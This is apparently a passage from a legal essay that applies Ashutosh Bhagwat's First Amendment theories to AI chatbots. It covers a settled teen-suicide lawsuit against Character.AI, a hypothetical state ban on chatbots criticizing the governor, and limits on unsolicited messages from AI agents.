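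The case never reached a final judgment. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed it in January 2026, giving the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings, which covered several families' suits.

Bhagwat's right to be left alone would not have helped Sewell, who wanted the conversations. Bhagwat would rather let minors or their parents opt out of targeted advertising than ban it for all minors, though he admits that parents are sometimes the problem. The same preference would favor parental controls over a ban on companion chatbots for minors. But parents can use such controls only if they know about the app, and the controls don't fix a defective design.

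### A ban on criticizing the governor

Suppose a state fines any company whose chatbot criticizes the governor. The developer could sue first, since it would pay the fine. It would claim an editorial right to carry speech the government dislikes, which Bhagwat considers the strongest editorial right a platform has. The state would answer that no employee wrote the criticism. The developer could reply that its staff chose to let the chatbot answer political questions candidly, and that the law forbids this policy. If that argument failed, the developer could invoke its users' rights, as Character Technologies did.

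If a state restricted chatbots, a columnist who uses one to draft criticism of the governor could sue over her own speech. The state would respond that she remains free to write without help. Under Bhagwat's 2015 argument, that freedom is not enough, because a state that may disable the tools for producing criticism can suppress much of it without punishing critics.

A voter who only wants to ask a chatbot whether the governor kept her promises would rely on *Lamont*. His case depends most on whether a chatbot's answer needs a speaker to be protected, although Bhagwat's self-government theory would support him. A neighbor who never uses chatbots would probably have no case, because the law doesn't directly deprive her of anything.

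The state would probably lose even if AI output received less protection than human speech. In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), the Supreme Court said that a government may ban libel but may not ban only the libel that criticizes the government. A state that lets chatbots praise but not criticize the governor is making that kind of distinction. The state would be left to argue that the output is not speech at all, and a judge might hesitate to accept that when it would permit open political censorship.

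### Unsolicited messages from AI agents

Suppose a state limits unsolicited messages from AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user with little supervision), and a political campaign instructs its agents to text every voter in a county. Many recipients would rather not get the texts, so listeners' interests do not all favor the sender. The campaign is the natural plaintiff. It has a message and chose to send it, so it has a stronger claim to be speaking than a developer whose chatbot answers a stranger's question.

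Under Bhagwat's approach, the result depends on how the state writes the law. If the law requires agents to stop once a recipient says "leave me alone", the campaign has no right to continue. He considers the federal Do Not Call Registry clearly constitutional for the same reason, and he says his argument could also support rules on spam emails and texts. He would want a refusal to expire after a while, perhaps weeks or months online, in case people change their minds.

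A flat ban on unsolicited messages from agents would be harder to defend, because the state would presume that nobody wants them. Both the campaign and a voter who was glad to learn of a rally could object to the ban. If it applied only to political messages, the state would also be choosing which content people may receive. None of these rules could extend to agents that post on public social media, where, in Bhagwat's view, some readers will essentially always be willing.

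AI agents create a difficulty that he did not discuss. His rule punishes a speaker who continues after a refusal, but a campaign could use a thousand agents to contact the same voter once each. If each agent counted as a separate speaker, the voter would have to refuse a thousand times. For the rule to work, a legislature would have to treat the campaign as the speaker, so that a refusal given to one agent applies to all of them. A registry like Do Not Call would spare the voter these repeated refusals, since one registration would cover every sender the law reaches.
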